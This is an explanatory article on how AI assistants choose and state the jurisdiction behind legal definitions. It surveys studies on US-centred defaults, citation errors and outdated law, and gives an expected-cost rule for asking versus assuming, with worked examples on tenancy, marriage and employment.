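|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 20.6 |
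| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | – | 10.2 | – |

Web search did not reduce US-centred answers overall. Across the three models that had it, the failure rate rose from 9.1 to 13.1 per cent. Gemini's rate fell by a statistically significant amount, while the rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude rose. The researchers tested only for reductions, so they did not establish whether the increases were significant. The overall result is not very surprising, because a search can find current law but can't determine which country's law applies when neither the question nor the tool's settings includes the country.

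The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, makes mistakes, which limits how far these rates can be trusted. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it catches. The paper's text reports an overall precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.75, but its breakdown by criterion lists 0.80 and 0.84. For US bias alone, precision is 0.72 and recall is 0.82, based on only 31 answers. The two human annotators also agreed least on this criterion, scoring 0.40 even after discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between the models therefore mean little, but the doubling of Claude's failure rate with search deserves attention.

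A rate of around 10 per cent is also weak evidence about legal questions. Only 247 of the 3,077 queries were about law, and many of the others, such as one asking for foods high in protein, gave little reason to mention any country's institutions. Almost every prompt in Wang and Suresh's study gave such a reason, which may help explain why they found American frameworks more often.

### Where the defaults come from

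Wang and Suresh suggest two causes. The first is the text that models learn from. Much English web text comes from the United States, so phrases such as "income tax" may often appear near the names of American agencies. Similarly, Chinese legal terms may appear mostly near the names of mainland institutions. The second is later training, which could have a similar effect if most of the people who write and rate the example answers are American.

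Mor-Lan and colleagues provide some evidence about the second cause. They compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. In every model family, the tuned version gave the American answer more often. It also tended to list more answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (r = 0.95). The researchers think that tuning teaches models to be helpful by covering more possibilities, and that the added possibility is usually the United States. Some of this is harmless, because a list that includes the user's country is better than one wrong answer. But the base models already leaned towards the United States, so tuning can't be the whole explanation.

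The frequency of words in training text doesn't fully explain a model's defaults either, so developers can't safely predict its default jurisdiction from its training data and have to test for it. When Miao and colleagues gave models no hints, most declined to name the user's country, and those that did name one usually chose the United States. Yet the models overwhelmingly answered in metric units, even for speed, where about 70 per cent of mentions in the web text the researchers checked used imperial units.

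### Privacy and the cost of a wrong guess

Someone can lose a legal right if an assistant guesses the wrong jurisdiction. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. An answer that states one deadline for everybody fails, because deadlines and remedies depend on the jurisdiction, the lease and the date of notice. Refusing to discuss housing law also fails. In the paper's preferred answer, the assistant explains the usual steps for requesting a repair and says it needs the tenant's location and the date of notice before giving a deadline.

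Using location data also reduces the user's privacy, by an amount that depends on how much detail the assistant needs. A country, or a state within a federal system, is usually enough to choose between legal definitions, and it reveals much less than a street address. A product can treat broad and precise locations differently. For example, DuckDuckGo says Duck.ai estimates a user's broad region without saving the IP address, and passes on the city only if the user turns that setting on.

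Many providers already hold this coarse information. According to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, Claude may use an IP address to find a consumer's city or region for features such as local search, which users can turn off. The company also infers country or region to enforce its terms and prevent abuse, and describes that collection as mandatory. Using the country to choose a legal definition would therefore require little new data, but it would be a new use of existing data, and someone asking a sensitive question about marriage or immigration may not expect it.

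Searching old conversations is harder to justify. Chats that reveal where someone lives can also reveal their religion, health or age, all of which Okite and colleagues list among the things a model might infer. The assistant would have to read a lot of personal material to find one fact, and their results suggest that it would often miss that fact. A saved note that the user can see and delete gives the same information with less intrusion.

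Asking users questions also collects data about them. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), an expert reviewer objected that a chatbot had put a user with an immigration question at risk by asking for sensitive information without any protection of confidentiality. An assistant may need to know which country someone lives in to work out which law applies, but it seldom needs to know their immigration status.

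For most legal questions, an assistant is justified in using a country or state that the product already knows, because it might otherwise apply the wrong law, but it should tell the user it is doing so. Saying "You seem to be in Scotland, so this is the Scottish rule" reveals only the region, and a user who is just visiting Edinburgh can correct the assumption. The assistant should ask for a precise location only when the answer depends on a local rule, such as a city's limit on rent increases.

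## Asking, assuming, or answering for several places

Even after weighing the clues, an assistant may know only which jurisdiction probably applies. Suppose a parent writes, "My daughter is 18. Is she legally an adult?" The age of majority, at which the law starts treating someone as an adult for most purposes, is 18 in England and Ontario, 19 in British Columbia and 20 in New Zealand. The assistant can respond in four ways.

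| Response | What the assistant might write | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Silent default | "Yes. She became an adult when she turned 18." | A parent in Vancouver gets a wrong answer and has no reason to doubt it |
| Stated assumption | "In Ontario, yes. Some other provinces set the age at 19, so tell me if she lives elsewhere." | The parent may skim past the name of the province |
| Clarifying question | "Which country, and which state or province, does she live in?" | The parent has to reply and wait, perhaps for nothing |
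| Short comparison | "She is an adult in England and Ontario, but not in British Columbia (19) or New Zealand (20)." | The list may leave out her home or grow too long to read |

With a stated assumption, the assistant names the jurisdiction it is relying on so that the user can correct it. This may take only a few more words than a silent default, but it gives the parent in Vancouver a chance to notice the mistake.

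Sometimes the assistant doesn't need to know the place. If the daughter were 25, she would be an adult practically everywhere, and asking where she lives would waste the parent's time. So it makes sense to check whether the definition differs between the plausible jurisdictions before choosing one.

### OpenAI's guideline

In its Model Spec guideline on uncertainty, assumptions and clarifying questions, OpenAI (2025) says the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The assistant should first try to fill the gap from the context or sources such as files and the web, and ask only if it is still uncertain. OpenAI prefers that it make an assumption the user can correct rather than ask a trivial question. Usually the assistant should attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious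 or the request is too unclear. It can also give a provisional answer along with its question.

Two of the guideline's examples show when OpenAI wants the assistant to assume a meaning and when to ask. In one, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. Asking whether they meant New York or Minnesota counts as a violation. In the other, a user asks who is on the Giants' roster. The assistant should ask whether they mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri Giants in Japan. It may also give a comprehensive answer, or go straight to San Francisco if its memory shows that the user supports that team.

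Without that memory, giving the San Francisco roster is a violation, even though the reply in the example names the team. So naming the assumption isn't always enough. The cases probably differ because a question about colleges points fairly clearly to one Rochester, whereas several well-known teams share the name Giants.

An assistant can assume a jurisdiction when one is much more likely than the others and a mistake would be easy to fix. If someone who rents a flat in Leeds asks whether an 18-year-old is an adult, the assistant can answer for England and say so. It has more reason to ask, or to answer for several places, when several jurisdictions are plausible and their definitions lead to different answers. This is common with remote work, where the employer and the worker may be in different countries.

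A third example in the guideline is a closer match when the stakes are high. A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask for the name of the medication. Guessing that it is ibuprofen or replying only "I can't answer that" violates the guideline. Likewise, an assistant that doesn't know which inheritance law applies to a widow should neither guess nor refuse to help her.

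Unlike in the first two examples, someone who asks a legal question may not notice that the answer is wrong for them. A football fan who gets a baseball roster will see the mistake immediately, but another country's definition of "employee" can sound plausible to someone who asked because they didn't know the rule.

#### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI's release notes for its December 2025 and August 2026 updates to the Spec mention no change to this guideline. A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026. It reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. On his reading, the model should cover every possible meaning of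 an ambiguous question if it can, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. That allows every response in the table except the silent default.

The revision also adds guidance on using memories and past conversations. According to KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should disclose its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly. Mowshowitz summarises another part of the guidance as using remembered information silently or naturally where possible. An assistant can follow both instructions by choosing between them according to the stakes. For example, it can use a remembered home city without comment to suggest a restaurant, but should name the city's country or state when it gives a legal definition.

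The models' actual behaviour can differ from this guidance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the new text. OpenAI said in March that it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models.

### An expected-cost rule

In a related guideline, OpenAI ranks the outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. If an assistant assumes a place without saying so, the user gets either the best outcome or the worst. Stating the assumption avoids both. But the ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another, so an assistant can't use it alone to decide when a guess is worth the risk.

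A simple calculation can help. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's guess is right, and *L* the loss if a wrong guess goes unnoticed. Let *c* be the cost to the user of answering a question, and *d* the chance that a user corrects a wrong assumption when the assistant states it. The expected costs are then:

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Silent default | (1 − p) × L |
| Stated assumption | (1 − p) × ((1 − d) × L + d × c) |
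| Clarifying question | c |

In the middle formula, users who notice a wrong assumption have to correct it, which takes about as much effort as answering a question would have. Users who don't notice it suffer the full loss. A clarifying question always adds *c*, because every user has to answer it, including those for whom the guess would have been right.

The figures below are illustrative, with costs in arbitrary units. In them, *c* is 5 and *d* is 0.8, so four users in five correct a wrong assumption.

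| Chance the guess is right (p) | Loss if unnoticed (L) | Silent default | Stated assumption | Clarifying question | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 30 | 7.2 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.70 | 10 | 3 | 1.8 | 5 | State the assumption |
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 1.2 | 5 | State the assumption |

In the first row, a wrong guess is fairly likely and would do serious harm, so it is worth asking the question. When a wrong guess is less likely or less harmful, there is more reason to state an assumption and answer.

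Asking and stating an assumption have the same expected loss when *c* equals the middle formula. With a loss of 100, a wrong guess has an average loss of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24, so the break-even point is where (1 − p) × 24 = 5, or *p* is about 0.79. The assistant should ask when *p* is below that value and state its assumption when *p* is above it. In general, the break-even value is 1 − c / ((1 − d) × L + d × c).

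This threshold depends heavily on how many users correct mistakes, as the next table shows. The table lists the value of *p* above which stating the assumption is better than asking, with *c* fixed at 5.

| Loss if unnoticed (L) | 80% of users correct it | 50% correct it | 20% correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The assistant needs to be almost certain of the user's location before assuming it if a mistake could lead to a loss of 1,000, but it should rarely ask if the loss would be only 10. Between those amounts, how it states the assumption matters, because a user is more likely to notice "In Ontario, yes" than a sentence about Ontario at the end of four paragraphs.

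Stating the assumption has a lower expected loss than a silent default whenever *L* is greater than *c*. The difference is (1 − p) × d × (L − c), or 3.8 units in the last row of the worked example. But the rule leaves out the time it takes to read the extra words. If the guess is 95 per cent likely to be right and the loss is only 10, the difference is 0.2, and the time spent reading even a short caveat could cancel that out.

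It is also easy to confuse *p*, the chance that the answer is right, with the chance that the place is right, which can be much lower. Suppose the assistant knows only that the parent of the 18-year-old is in Canada. Ontario has about two-fifths of the population, so guessing Ontario would often be wrong. But about four in five Canadians live in a province where the age of majority is 18, so the answer "yes" has a *p* of about 0.8. With a loss of 100, the expected loss would be 4.8 for a stated assumption and 5 for a question. Because the inputs are invented, that difference is too small to matter.

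A short comparison of several places may work better than asking or assuming. Let *r* be the effort of reading it and *q* the chance that it includes the user's jurisdiction. If users whose jurisdiction is missing notice and reply, the comparison takes r + (1 − q) × c units of effort, which is less than asking whenever r is less than q × c. Canada's provinces and territories fall into two groups, so a one-sentence comparison can cover them all. This makes *q* equal to 1, and reading the sentence might take 2 units of effort. The comparison is then the best response to the Canadian parent. It would be a poor response to "Am I an employee?", because each country's test could take a paragraph to explain and the reader would have to apply several of them.

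### Where the rule falls short

#### Users who do not know which law governs

The rule only holds if users always answer the question correctly, but they may not know which law applies to them. If one user in ten gives a wrong answer that leads to the full loss of 100, the expected loss from asking is 15 units, not 5. These users would also struggle to correct a stated assumption. If *d* falls to 0.5, the expected loss from stating the assumption at a *p* of 0.7 is 15.75. Asking still has a slightly lower expected loss, but neither response protects the user well.

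The assistant can reduce this problem by asking for a fact instead of a legal conclusion. Most people know where they married or where they normally work, even if they have never heard of governing law. The remote worker in Lisbon whose contract chooses English law might reasonably say "English law" if asked which law governs the job, and so miss the protection of Portuguese dismissal rules. The assistant would get a more useful answer by asking, "Which country do you usually work in?"

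The question should also offer the likely options, as in OpenAI's Giants example. "Does she live in Ontario, British Columbia or somewhere else?" takes less effort to answer than "Please specify the relevant jurisdiction." If the user still doesn't know, the assistant can explain how the answer changes for each option and which document or office could settle it.

#### Repeated questions

The calculation treats each question separately, but someone dealing with a redundancy or a divorce may ask dozens. A wrong assumption can spoil all the answers, and one clarifying question at the start can prevent that. Suppose the guess is 95 per cent likely to be right, each unnoticed mistake carries a penalty of 100, and a user either corrects the first wrong assumption or never does. Stating the assumption then has a total expected penalty of 4.2 over four questions, against 5 for asking once. Over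 five questions it rises to 5.2, so asking at the start becomes slightly better.

That only works if the assistant remembers the answer and the same law still applies. A user's home may determine which law applies to a question about tenancy, but not to one about a wedding abroad. KIberblick reports that under OpenAI's new guidance, the model should not store a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. By the same reasoning, if someone asks about a sister's job in Ontario, the assistant shouldn't record Ontario as the user's own home.

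If every reply names the jurisdiction, users may start to skip it, as they would constant legal warnings. OpenAI similarly warns in its rules for agents that asking people to confirm trivial actions can train them to approve everything automatically. The assistant can state its assumption once and repeat it only when the place changes or the stakes rise.

#### Agents with no user present

An agent is an assistant that takes actions, such as filing forms or making payments, often with nobody watching. Suppose a company asks one to set up payroll, and it has to decide which workers are employees. The agent can write down the jurisdiction it assumed, but that helps only if someone reads the note before the payroll runs. If nobody does, *d* is zero and stating the assumption is no better than a silent default. With a *p* of 0.95 and a loss of 100, the expected loss from a stated assumption rises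 from 1.2 to 5. Asking is also more disruptive, because the work may stop for hours until someone replies.

The best time to ask is therefore before the agent starts. OpenAI requires the user and the assistant to share a "scope of autonomy", which sets out what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must pause for approval. In one example, before booking a user's business trip to London, the assistant lists the dates, the budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, then asks for corrections. A payroll agent could likewise list the workers and the country whose definition of "employee" it will use for each. The user can then answer one set of questions while still present.

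New facts can still emerge later. KIberblick describes an example from the October 2026 Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying when the bank details have changed. A payroll agent could pause when a worker moves to another country. If it can't reach anyone, it can prepare the new filing without submitting it, so that any mistake can be undone. OpenAI tells agents to favour reversible steps and, where the user's goals are unclear, to minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause.

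Some software can't accept a question as a reply. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the assistant to translate Python code into JavaScript and return only valid code. The assistant should choose a common environment, Node.js, and say so in a code comment rather than ask where the code will run. Similarly, an agent that fills in a database could record the jurisdiction and statute it assumed beside each classification. If the assumption proved wrong, a reviewer could then find every affected record, though some people might already have received the wrong pay.

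### How often models ask, and how users react

Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognised an ambiguous query when explicitly asked whether it was ambiguous, but rarely revealed that uncertainty when they simply had to answer it. A model that applies American law to a question with no location may therefore be able to identify the missing fact if prompted to check. This makes a separate check before answering ("Does the answer depend on where the user is?") worth trying, although the study did not concern legal definitions specifically.

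Giving the models retrieved text reliably improved their answers, but it helped them recognise ambiguity only modestly and unevenly. It also made them less likely to ask for more information, whether or not the query was ambiguous. This could help explain why web search did not reduce US-centred answers overall in *WildSEEK*. A page about American employment law gives the model enough material for a fluent answer, so the model may not check which country the question concerns. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

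Human conversation may not be a good model for legal questions. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and language models working from instructions in a shared task. People rarely asked about ambiguous wording directly. Speakers often seemed to leave things vague to save time when a longer instruction would not have helped complete the task. The models sometimes asked. For instance, when an instruction mentioned "the previous one", a model offered two possible meanings and asked which was right.

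The people in that study could safely ask less often because important ambiguities tended to come up again later in the conversation, when someone had to clarify or confirm. But a person who receives the wrong legal definition may end the conversation and act on it. An assistant trained to imitate ordinary human dialogue could therefore ask about jurisdiction too rarely, even if it asks about as often as people do in other conversations.

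OpenAI's product notes suggest that users dislike interruptions. When the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said it had reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends in response to user feedback. Later that month it cut back on phrases such as "If you want…". In January it had shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time in some settings because users preferred faster responses. These notes support giving *c* a value above zero, but they don't show how many users object to a question that prevents a serious mistake.

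A developer who trains a model to leave out caveats may also teach it to leave out phrases like "in Ontario" that show where an answer applies. User ratings can reinforce this, because someone who never discovers that an answer assumed the wrong jurisdiction may rate it highly. To set *d* realistically, a developer would need to know how often people notice and correct a wrong jurisdiction, which satisfaction scores don't measure.

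## Finding the current definition and stating its limits

An assistant that knows or has assumed the jurisdiction still has to find the definition, check that it has the right version and tell the user its limits. Suppose a tenant in Berlin asks, "Can I object to my landlord's notice by email?" German law clearly applies, but the answer depends on which section of the German Civil Code covers the objection and on whether the tenant sends it before or after January 1, 2025.

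### The parts of a sound answer

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* proposes five conditions for relying on a legal source. The source must exist, apply in the jurisdiction, be current, have the legal force the answer gives it, and support the claim. In the paper's main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. One federal rule sets a 30-day limit, but the next provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer of 30 days that cites the first rule would be wrong, even though it would pass a check for invented citations.

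Users can check an answer against these conditions only if it includes the facts they depend on. A sound answer about a legal definition has six parts:

1. **Place.** The assistant names the jurisdiction alongside its direct answer.
2. **Statute or ruling.** It gives the section or case, and makes clear if the source is weaker than a statute, such as an agency's guidance page or a trial court's decision.
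3. **Purpose.** It states what the definition is for, such as listing endangered species or labelling jam.
4. **Date.** It gives the date of the version it used. The version that counts is usually the one in force when the events happened, which may not be today's.
5. **What the definition does not decide.** It mentions the nearby question that the user is most likely to think it has answered.
6. **When to see a lawyer.** It names the event that would make advice worth paying for, such as a deadline or a court summons.

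The first four parts come first because a mistake in any of them can make the rest irrelevant. Short answers can leave out some parts. For example, someone curious whether a tomato is a fruit under European jam rules needs to know where the definition applies and for what purpose, but hardly needs to be referred to a lawyer.

Models often recommend a lawyer at the start of a conversation but less often later. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* tested 23 models with questions based on 65 US court cases about unlicensed legal help. The models suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81 per cent of replies, but firmly in only 61.5 per cent. The rate fell between the first reply and the second for 22 models, with a median drop of 12.6 percentage points. Newer models also seemed to refer people less often, though that trend was not statistically significant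 (p = 0.077). A referral tied to a specific event may work better than a standard closing line, because the assistant can raise it whenever the event comes up.

The fifth part also matters for a legal reason. In the United States, anyone may generally explain what the law is, but only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. An assistant that explains what "employee" means in California is giving information, but it comes closer to giving legal advice if it tells a user that they are one. Whether a chatbot can break these rules is disputed, and OpenAI argues in a pending case that ChatGPT is a tool, not a "person" that could practise law.

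### When a term has no exact match

A user may ask in one language about a term from another country's law that has no counterpart in the user's own legal system, or has one that matches only for some purposes. Krallmann, in *When Legal AI Sounds Right But Fails Across Borders*, calls this the equivalence problem. He runs a company that sells comparative legal data, and his sponsored article contains no measurements, but the problem is real. *TransLaw* (2025) reports that some models translated Hong Kong judgments poorly because they knew too little about Hong Kong's legal system.

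The natural English translation of the French *pacte civil de solidarité*, or PACS, is "civil partnership". A PACS is a contract through which two adults organise their life together. They can end it by joint declaration, or either partner can end it by having formal notice served on the other. A surviving partner inherits nothing without a will. An English civil partnership is much closer to marriage. Under section 1 of the Civil Partnership Act, reproduced in vLex's *Civil Partnership Act 2004* (2004), it "ends only on death, dissolution or annulment", and dissolving one in England takes a court order. If there is no will, the survivor inherits as a spouse would. A bereaved partner in Lyon who reads "civil partnership" and looks up an English guide would therefore expect an inheritance that French law doesn't give them.

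Yet English law sometimes treats a French PACS as a civil partnership. Harte (2024), in *Are overseas relationships recognised as civil partnerships in England and Wales?*, explains that a foreign relationship can qualify either because it is listed in Schedule 20 to the Civil Partnership Act 2004 or because it meets certain general conditions. The PACS is listed, so a couple with a PACS who move to England may count as civil partners without registering again.

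Even then, the two don't fully match. The law firm Rayden Solicitors gives the example of François and Gabriel, who registered a PACS in December 1999. If they dissolved it in Wales in December 2020, their PACS would have lasted 21 years, but the general rule would treat them as civil partners for only 15, because the British Act took effect in December 2005. The difference could affect a financial settlement, since courts consider how long a relationship lasted.

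The assistant should therefore keep the French term, explain what it does in France, and say for which purposes English law treats it as a civil partnership. This takes two or three sentences because no single English word conveys all of it.

A model can answer correctly about the law in one place but assign rules to the wrong places when asked about several. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 55 legal issues in China, California and Germany. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent. When the question named one place, GPT-5.6 chose the right answer 99.6 per cent of the time. When it had to match each of the three places to a conclusion from a shared list, it got all three right in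 only 43.7 per cent of cases, compared with 86.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

Both figures need some caution. The researchers dropped or rewrote any question on which three other models disagreed, which removed many hard questions and raised the single-place scores. When GPT-5.6 failed the matching task, it usually got all three places wrong together, so the format may have been as much of a problem as the law. Its citations were weak in every task, which is a good reason to look up the source.

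### Invented and misdescribed law in three cities

*Place Matters* measured how often models get the law wrong in different places. The researchers took 100 problems from a Reddit legal advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment, family law, and crime and traffic. They removed clues to the location, then asked about each problem as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. In one problem, a landlord still hasn't returned a deposit 45 days after the lease ended.

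The researchers tested the versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro available in late 2024. Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. They ran every question ten times and kept the most frequent response. Two qualified lawyers then found the cited provisions online and compared them with the summaries. The table combines the three models' results, with 300 responses for each city.

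| City | Any error (%) | Major error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45 | 24 |
| London | 55 | 37 |
| Sydney | 61 | 46 |

A minor error could be as small as citing the wrong subsection for a correct rule, so the second column is a better measure of the risk to users. Major errors were nearly twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles. Models rarely invented a statute (0.5 per cent of responses). When they made an error, they usually cited a real statute but got the provision or its content wrong, which a user is much less likely to notice.

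The size of the jurisdiction may explain part of the gap. When models answered Sydney questions using Australia's federal employment statute, 39 per cent of their responses contained an error. All 32 responses that cited the New South Wales tenancy statute contained one. The researchers suspect that the training data includes less text about state law, but they couldn't inspect it.

The study covered only three large English-speaking cities, and the models may do worse on smaller places. The forum's users are mostly American, so the choice of problems may have favoured Los Angeles. The lawyers checked the summaries of the law but not the models' answers. If a model replied that no written law applied, the researchers counted that as no error, which made Gemini look more accurate, since it gave that reply in a quarter of its responses. All three models are now two years old and answered without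 web search.

Newer work suggests that models still handle some places' laws better than others. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three models answered questions about the EU's data protection law almost perfectly in both English and Arabic, but when asked about Saudi Arabia's, they invented most of their citations in both languages. The models gave 91 per cent of the invented citations a confidence score of 0.8 or higher, so asking a model how sure it is would have caught few of them. A definition from a court ruling also needs more checking than one from a statute. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), models got 66.9 per cent of their references to court decisions wrong, compared with 14.8 per cent of their references to statutes.

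These error rates are lower than some early ones. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave false answers to between 58 and 88 per cent of specific questions about random US federal cases. Progress has been uneven. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on drafting legal documents. The share of case citations that were invented or mismatched fell from about 25 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 1.23 per cent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1.

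### Why definitions go out of date

A model learns definitions from text collected before a certain date, its training cutoff. If a court or legislature later changes a definition, the model keeps the old one until its developer retrains it or gives it newer text. Retraining may not fix this immediately, because far more web pages will describe the old definition than the new one.

A court ruling can be harder to notice than an amendment because it may leave the words of the statute unchanged. The Supreme Court struck down the federal definition of marriage in *United States v. Windsor* in 2013, but the old wording stayed in the United States Code until Congress replaced it in 2022. An assistant that looked up the section in 2015 could have quoted it accurately and still given a definition that was no longer in force.

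*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses the Berlin tenant's question to illustrate the effect of an amendment. German law distinguishes "written form", which requires a handwritten signature, from "text form", which requires only a legible statement that names its sender and is stored on a durable medium. An email counts as text form but not as written form. Before January 1, 2025, a tenant's objection to a notice had to be in written form. Since then, text form has been enough.

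The researchers asked two models 115 questions about recent amendments to German law. Both models' training data predated the amendments. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks from a model judge, whose scores largely agreed with a legal expert's.

| What the model could use | GPT-5.1, outcome | GPT-5.1, version of the law | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, version of the law |
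|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40 | 14 | 24 | 5 |
| Web search | 47 | 17 | 63 | 56 |
| Dated statutes, selected from a table of contents | 83 | 73 | 83 | 71 |
| Dated statutes, selected by similarity to the question | 83 | 75 | 87 | 70 |

The memory-only outcomes are inflated because many questions had a yes-or-no answer that a model could guess. Neither model got full marks for its reasoning on any question. Claude declined to answer 22 times, and GPT-5.1 never did.

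The dated collections did best because the system read the date of the events from the question and removed every version of the law not in force then. Real users often leave the date out, so an assistant may have to ask for it. Both models are old, and current search tools may do better.

#### What search repairs

Search can supply a definition newer than the model, but the model may still pick the wrong version. *WildSEEK* also found that search didn't make answers less US-centred overall.

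Some questions about past events need the earlier law. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, 2026) gave nine models facts from Chinese civil cases decided after the Civil Code replaced several earlier statutes in 2021. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the earlier law did. When asked directly, though, the models could tell old provisions from new ones at least 88 per cent of the time. A hint about how laws apply over time raised GPT-5.4's score on the old-law cases from 0.20 to 0.47 at its medium reasoning setting. Telling an assistant to check the date of the events is therefore worthwhile, but doesn't solve the problem.

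Official websites can also mislead. The UK's legislation site still carries the original 2004 list of foreign partnerships, *Meaning of overseas relationship*, which doesn't include Ecuador, although the December 2014 version in *Civil Partnership Act 2004* (2014) does. The page with the 2014 version has a notice that the schedule is "up to date" to March 21, 2024, so an assistant that relied on the notice could present a 2014 list as a 2024 one.

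Sometimes the amending law doesn't write out the new definition. The *Civil Partnership (Scotland) Act 2020* repeals the words "of the same sex" in section 1 of the Civil Partnership Act 2004, so a reader has to apply that change to the 2004 text. Models do this unreliably. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which they produced the exact amended text for 50 per cent of single amendments and 21 per cent of chains of amendments. An assistant should look for an official consolidated version before attempting its own.

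If an assistant finds no suitable definition, it should say so. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) removed the correct answer from 1,670 multiple-choice questions about what US cases had decided and added a "none of these" option. Six generative models still chose a wrong answer to 38 to 86 per cent of the questions. These were mostly cheap models with little time to reason, so the strongest assistants may do better.

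### A poor answer rewritten

Suppose the Berlin tenant asks about the email in December 2026 and receives this reply:

> No. The law requires you to object in writing, so an email isn't valid. Send your landlord a signed letter.

A tenant with weeks to spare would lose only the price of a stamp, because a signed letter also satisfies the new rule. But someone reading it on the last day for objecting might give up. A better answer would be:

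> Yes, if you rent your home in Germany, an email that names you as the sender is enough. Since January 1, 2025, section 574b of the Civil Code (BGB) has let tenants object to a landlord's notice in "text form" (*Textform*), which needs no handwritten signature. This applies only to your objection. A notice ending the tenancy still needs a signature, and whether your reasons count as hardship is a separate question. Your objection should normally reach the landlord at least two months before the tenancy ends. If that date is close, or you have received court papers, it would be best to contact a tenants' association or a lawyer now.

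The new first sentence corrects the outcome and limits it to homes in Germany, because the section doesn't protect someone renting a shop. The section number lets the tenant check the rule and show it to the landlord. "Text form" replaces "in writing" because many English speakers would consider an email writing, so the poor answer's wording hides the distinction in German law. Keeping the German word also helps the tenant search for it.

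The date explains why the landlord may insist on a signed letter, or why an older website may list one as a requirement. Without the sentence about the rule's limits, the tenant might think email is always enough and later email their own notice to leave, which would be invalid. The tenant can tell from the deadline and the mention of court papers when to get help.

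## Worked cases: employee and marriage

A courier who delivers restaurant meals through an app asks an assistant, "Am I an employee?" The answer depends on where the courier works, even though the work may be much the same in each place. In London the answer is probably no, although the courier may still have a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. In Los Angeles it is probably no under state law, but federal law has its own test. In Madrid it is probably yes.

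"Married" causes a different problem because couples take the status with them when they move, and even a couple who never move can count as married for one purpose and unmarried for another.

### Employee

Most people would call anyone who has a job with a company an employee. Legislatures use the word to decide who gets particular rights, and they define it differently. Delivery platforms usually call their couriers self-employed or independent contractors, but that label seldom determines a courier's legal status, because courts in all three cities look mainly at how the person works in practice.

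#### London

British employment law divides people who work into employees, workers and the self-employed. Under section 230 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employee is someone who works under a contract of employment. The Act's definition of "worker" covers every employee, and also people who agree to do work personally for a business that isn't their client or customer. Everyone else is self-employed. Lawyers often use "worker" to mean only workers who aren't employees.

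In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), the leading case on workers, the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Uber's argument that it was only an intermediary and that its drivers contracted directly with passengers. Simmons & Simmons' *Supreme Court has confirmed Uber drivers are workers* explains that the Court decided worker status by interpreting the statute rather than the contract, because otherwise a company could avoid the minimum wage by drafting its terms carefully. The judges pointed out that Uber set the fares and the contract terms, penalised drivers who declined too many trips, used passengers' ratings to manage drivers, and restricted drivers' contact with passengers.

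The Court also had to decide when the drivers were working. According to CMS's *The Supreme Court rules that Uber drivers are workers* (2021), they were workers whenever they were in their territory with the app on and ready to accept trips, so time spent waiting for a passenger counted as work.

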